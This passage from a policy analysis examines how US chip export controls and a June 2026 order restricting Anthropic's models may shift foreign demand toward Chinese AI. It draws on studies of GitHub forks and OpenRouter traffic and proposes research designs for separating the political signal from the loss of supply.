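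In June 2026 the US government restricted American models directly. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable or Mythos. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreigners from Americans, especially foreigners living in the United States, so it disabled both models for everyone. International access to Fable returned on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the government published no criteria for the order and at first exempted no allies. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

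### Fewer chips, open weights and a political signal

Controls can change foreign demand for Chinese AI in at least three ways, and they don't all push in the same direction.

The chip controls limit the computing power Chinese developers have to train and run models, which should make Chinese AI less attractive. According to figures Luong collected, xAI used about 33 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. The controls are probably not the only reason for this gap. Four American technology companies made at least $350 billion in capital investments in 2025, while China's major cloud providers made less than $40 billion, although another estimate puts the Chinese figure at $98 billion. Chinese companies might have invested more if they could have bought the best chips.

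A developer that is short of chips can release its model's weights and let users or cloud companies run it at their own expense. Suppose a Chinese developer has enough chips for 10 million users and 50 million people want its model. If the model is closed, 40 million of them have to wait or go elsewhere, but if it is open-weight, cloud companies in Ohio or Frankfurt can serve them on American chips. The November rule concerns computing power for Chinese companies, so it presumably doesn't stop an American cloud provider from running Kimi for American customers. Chip controls can therefore make an open-weight model worse by limiting its training, but they do little to limit how many foreigners use it.

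It is unclear how much the controls have encouraged Chinese developers to release their models openly. Luong calls it an open question whether China's approach reflects a real preference or necessity. Meta faced no comparable restrictions on buying chips and still released its Llama models openly, so developers can have other reasons for open release.

Controls may also send a political signal. A Chinese user may take them as evidence that the United States is hostile, while a French or Brazilian user may conclude that American suppliers are unreliable. The first reaction is close to consumer animosity, but a user can have the second without disliking Americans. Cheng found that stories of victimhood about a sanctioned Chinese hardware company carried over to judgments of foreign AI. This is the best evidence so far for the first reaction, though it concerns opinions rather than use.

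Several commentators describe the second reaction, but there is little data on it. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the June order revealed a "kill switch", and that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi won't fully commit to technology that officials can turn off. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that European and Asian customers were looking to "less erratic sources". Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says that countries turning away from American AI would probably choose Chinese AI.

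Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others GPS in a crisis, and that possibility alone led Europe to build Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. The comparison supports the idea that governments will pay for alternatives. It is less useful for predicting what users will do, because Europeans kept using GPS after Galileo arrived, and most of their phones use both.

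The simple model of choice described earlier can include all three effects. Let c be the loss in a Chinese model's appeal from the shortage of computing power, o the gain from open release and g the gain from the political signal:

net advantage = d − s − c + o + g

Take a country where the Chinese model would have 40 per cent of users without any controls. The numbers are again only illustrative:

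| Loss from fewer chips (c) | Gain from open release (o) | Gain from the signal (g) | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 38% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

In the last row, the controls make the Chinese model worse but still give it more users abroad. Nobody has measured c, o or g for a real country.

### How Chinese developers reacted to American policy

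*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to study these reactions. It combines policy documents, model releases, scientific papers and patents with records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also counts GitHub forks, which are copies of a project that developers make in their own accounts.

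They looked at the weeks around four American policy events:

- the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, which funded domestic chipmaking
- the first broad controls on advanced AI chips, on 7 October 2022
- the expansion of those controls on 17 October 2023
- a further revision of the export rules on 2 December 2024.

After these events, weekly forks (copies) of language-model projects by developers the study associates with China rose by an average of 0.143 per project, or about one for every seven projects. Among developers it associates with the United States, the increase was 0.012, or about one for every 83 projects. The gap was widest around the events that directly restricted chips.

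The study's main weakness is that it uses the time of day to decide who is Chinese, counting forks before 18:00 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time, so the "Chinese" hours run from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing. They also cover the whole working day in India, nearly all of it in Europe and the morning in New York. The Chinese group gets 18 hours of the day and the American group 6, so if forks had risen evenly around the clock, the Chinese increase would have been three times as large as the American one. It was 12 times as large. The uneven hours alone can't explain that, but Europeans and Indians could have made many of the extra forks.

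Another problem is that the study measures changes from the week before each event, which in October 2022 fell almost entirely in China's National Day holiday. Chinese developers would have been more active afterwards regardless of US policy. Jin and colleagues also compared language-model projects with other software, which should remove much of the holiday effect, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 don't include that correction.

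The comparison with other software can't account for the release of new AI models. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, within five weeks of the last event, and many Chinese developers would have copied it even if American export rules hadn't changed. With only four events, one popular release can change the average a lot.

The design therefore doesn't support a causal claim, and Jin and colleagues write only that containment is "associated with" a more open Chinese ecosystem. The policy documents in their study point to another cause. The Chinese government was encouraging open innovation in 2015 and promoted open-source communities in its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, both before the October 2022 controls.

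If the increase in forks was a real reaction, its speed suggests that developers were responding to the signal. Chips already in a data centre keep working after a new export rule, so a shortage takes time to develop. Developers who copied more open projects within five weeks were probably preparing for trouble they expected. They were turning to open models in general, not specifically to Chinese ones. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers also used American open models extensively, so an American company could have met some of this demand.

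### Chinese models in papers and patents

Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers mentioned Chinese open models at broadly comparable rates, counting any paper that named one in its title or abstract. Dunivin found a much larger gap, but only among papers that used a single model family.

American patents were an exception, as they often mentioned Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Researchers at American companies did write papers about the Chinese models, so Jin and colleagues suspect that companies avoid naming them in legal documents. If so, political stigma affected disclosure, as it may have with Cursor. But publication delays could also explain the gap. The US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, so most applications that companies wrote after DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 would not have appeared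 before the second half of 2026. Llama and ChatGPT had about two more years to appear in published applications.

### What happened when Fable went offline

The June 2026 order looks like a better test because it was prominent and had a precise date. Z.ai tried to benefit from it. When the company announced GLM-5.2 a few days later, it wrote that frontier intelligence “should not belong to only a few people”, and its shares rose by more than 30 per cent in a day, according to Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. Paul Triolo, a consultant Gordon interviewed, expected companies and governments to explore models from Mistral, the Canadian company Cohere and Chinese developers. Japan, however, suggested that it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences, so it had probably not lost faith in American suppliers in general.

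*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked each developer's share of OpenRouter's traffic before and during the shutdown, and concluded that Z.ai had eaten Anthropic's share. Adding up the other developers gives a different picture:

| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI and Google | Z.ai | Four other Chinese developers | All five Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before Fable) | 19.1% | 13.9% | 0% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
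| 9–15 (Fable released, then withdrawn) | 20.7% | 11.6% | 0% | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 (GLM-5.2 released) | 17.7% | 12.0% | 4.7% | 62.5% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 11.8% | 6.7% | 59.1% | 65.8% |

Z.ai's share rose quickly, but the combined share of the five Chinese developers fell slightly. Most of Z.ai's gain seems to have come from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent. The zeros in the table slightly understate Z.ai's earlier share, because the same analysis shows an older Z.ai model handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, less than 2 per cent of the traffic. Developers missing from the table had nearly 5 per cent in the last week, and some may also be Chinese. Even so, there is no sign of a general rush from American to Chinese models.

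Anthropic didn't lose much either. Its traffic fell by about 5 per cent between the second week and the last, and was still higher than before it released Fable. One reason may be that few customers needed its best model. Two months later, when Fable was available again, it made up only 6 per cent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

The release of GLM-5.2 also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the restrictions on foreign demand, just as DeepSeek's breakthrough made it hard to explain why Chinese companies adopted AI faster in 2025. GLM-5.2 cost a tenth as much as Fable and was good at coding, so it would have attracted users whenever it was released.

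OpenRouter's totals also combine Americans with everyone else. The order was a warning to foreigners, and their reaction could be hard to see in the combined figures. The totals would miss slow reactions too. A French ministry that decided in June 2026 to stop relying on American models might not sign a contract with another supplier until 2027.

### Recalibrating the controls or tightening them

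In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (RAND, 2026), Daniels and Dohmen worry about the influence China could gain by spreading its technology. They recommend stronger American support for open models, incentives for companies to license their models permissively, and recalibrated export controls.

The first two recommendations don't depend on the signalling effect. A good American model that is free to download could win over a developer in Nairobi who cares only about price and quality, whatever Washington does about chips. Recalibrating the controls, however, would increase foreign use of American AI only if the present controls put people off American suppliers or push Chinese developers towards open release. If they do neither, looser controls would mainly give Chinese developers more chips and make their models more competitive.

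Some criticism of the controls doesn't depend on the signal. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint. If that is right, c is small, and even a weak signal could outweigh it.

The best case for strict controls also starts from these leaks. If Chinese companies have obtained large numbers of restricted chips, their success doesn't show what they could do under controls that worked. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim of RAND argued that DeepSeek's rise in early 2025 showed a need for smarter, better enforced controls, and that lifting them would be a mistake. Chinese developers are also still behind. DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the frontier, according to Gordon. Better enforcement might widen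 that gap, which matters because the previous section's forecast depended more on quality and price than on stigma.

Anthropic backs strong export controls to prevent authoritarian countries from developing frontier AI that could threaten national security. Supporters of strict controls who share that aim may reasonably accept losing a few points of market share in Indonesia.

As an argument about adoption, though, the case for strict controls assumes that the signal they send abroad is weak. This is easy to accept for China, where OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve customers, so Chinese anger at the chip controls costs them few sales. The assumption matters much more in countries where American companies have customers to lose.

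The effect on foreign demand also depends on what the controls cover. Chip controls on China take nothing away from a customer in France, but the June order did. The promotional quotation for *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), an episode with the policy analyst Chris McGuire as a guest, was a complaint that Canadians couldn't use the American models while loopholes let the chips that make them go to China. A government could instead strictly enforce the chip controls on China and guarantee allies access to finished models. This would keep the loss from fewer chips but avoid much of the signal to foreign buyers. The November rule fits this approach only partly, because it closes a loophole for Chinese companies but also signals to buyers in five other countries that Washington doesn't trust them with chips.

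### Separating the signal from lost supply

The way Anthropic carried out the June order created an unusual opportunity for research. Americans and foreigners lost Fable for the same period, so the loss of supply was the same for both. Only the foreigners had learned that Washington wanted to exclude them. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* already uses the shutdown as a natural experiment, because it happened regardless of what users wanted, but measures programmers' productivity. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) could be a model for a study of demand, which would calculate:

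signal = change in American models' share among foreign customers − the same change among American customers

If the share fell from 40 to 32 per cent among foreign customers and from 45 to 42 per cent among Americans, the signal would account for 5 of the 8 points lost abroad. Subtracting the American change removes the effect of losing Fable and most of the effect of GLM-5.2. Foreign customers may be keener on cheap models, which would leave some of the GLM-5.2 effect in the result, but researchers could correct for that using earlier Chinese releases, as in the event study above. The result would be slightly too low if the shutdown made Americans nervous about relying on Anthropic.

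Countries that kept full access to American AI services offer a cleaner test. The November rule requires licences for chips sold to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but it doesn't stop anyone there from using ChatGPT or Claude. The exemption for American-owned buyers should also protect the American services' own capacity in those countries. If use of American AI there still falls relative to similar countries that the rule did not add, such as Mexico and the Philippines, lost supply can't be the reason. Web-traffic data like those in the RAND study of 135 countries could show such a fall within months, but they would miss governments and large companies, which are probably the customers most worried about being cut off.

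Animosity towards the United States and fear of being cut off would both reduce the use of ChatGPT, so a study should look at which models people switch to in order to tell the two apart. A company that only fears being cut off could safely move to a downloaded American model, such as Llama, while one that is angry at the United States would avoid that too.

Beijing may provide the same test in reverse if it goes ahead with the export restrictions mentioned in the previous section. If many foreign companies then stopped using copies of Qwen and Kimi that still worked, before a better alternative appeared, that would be good evidence that a government's unreliability alone can drive customers away.
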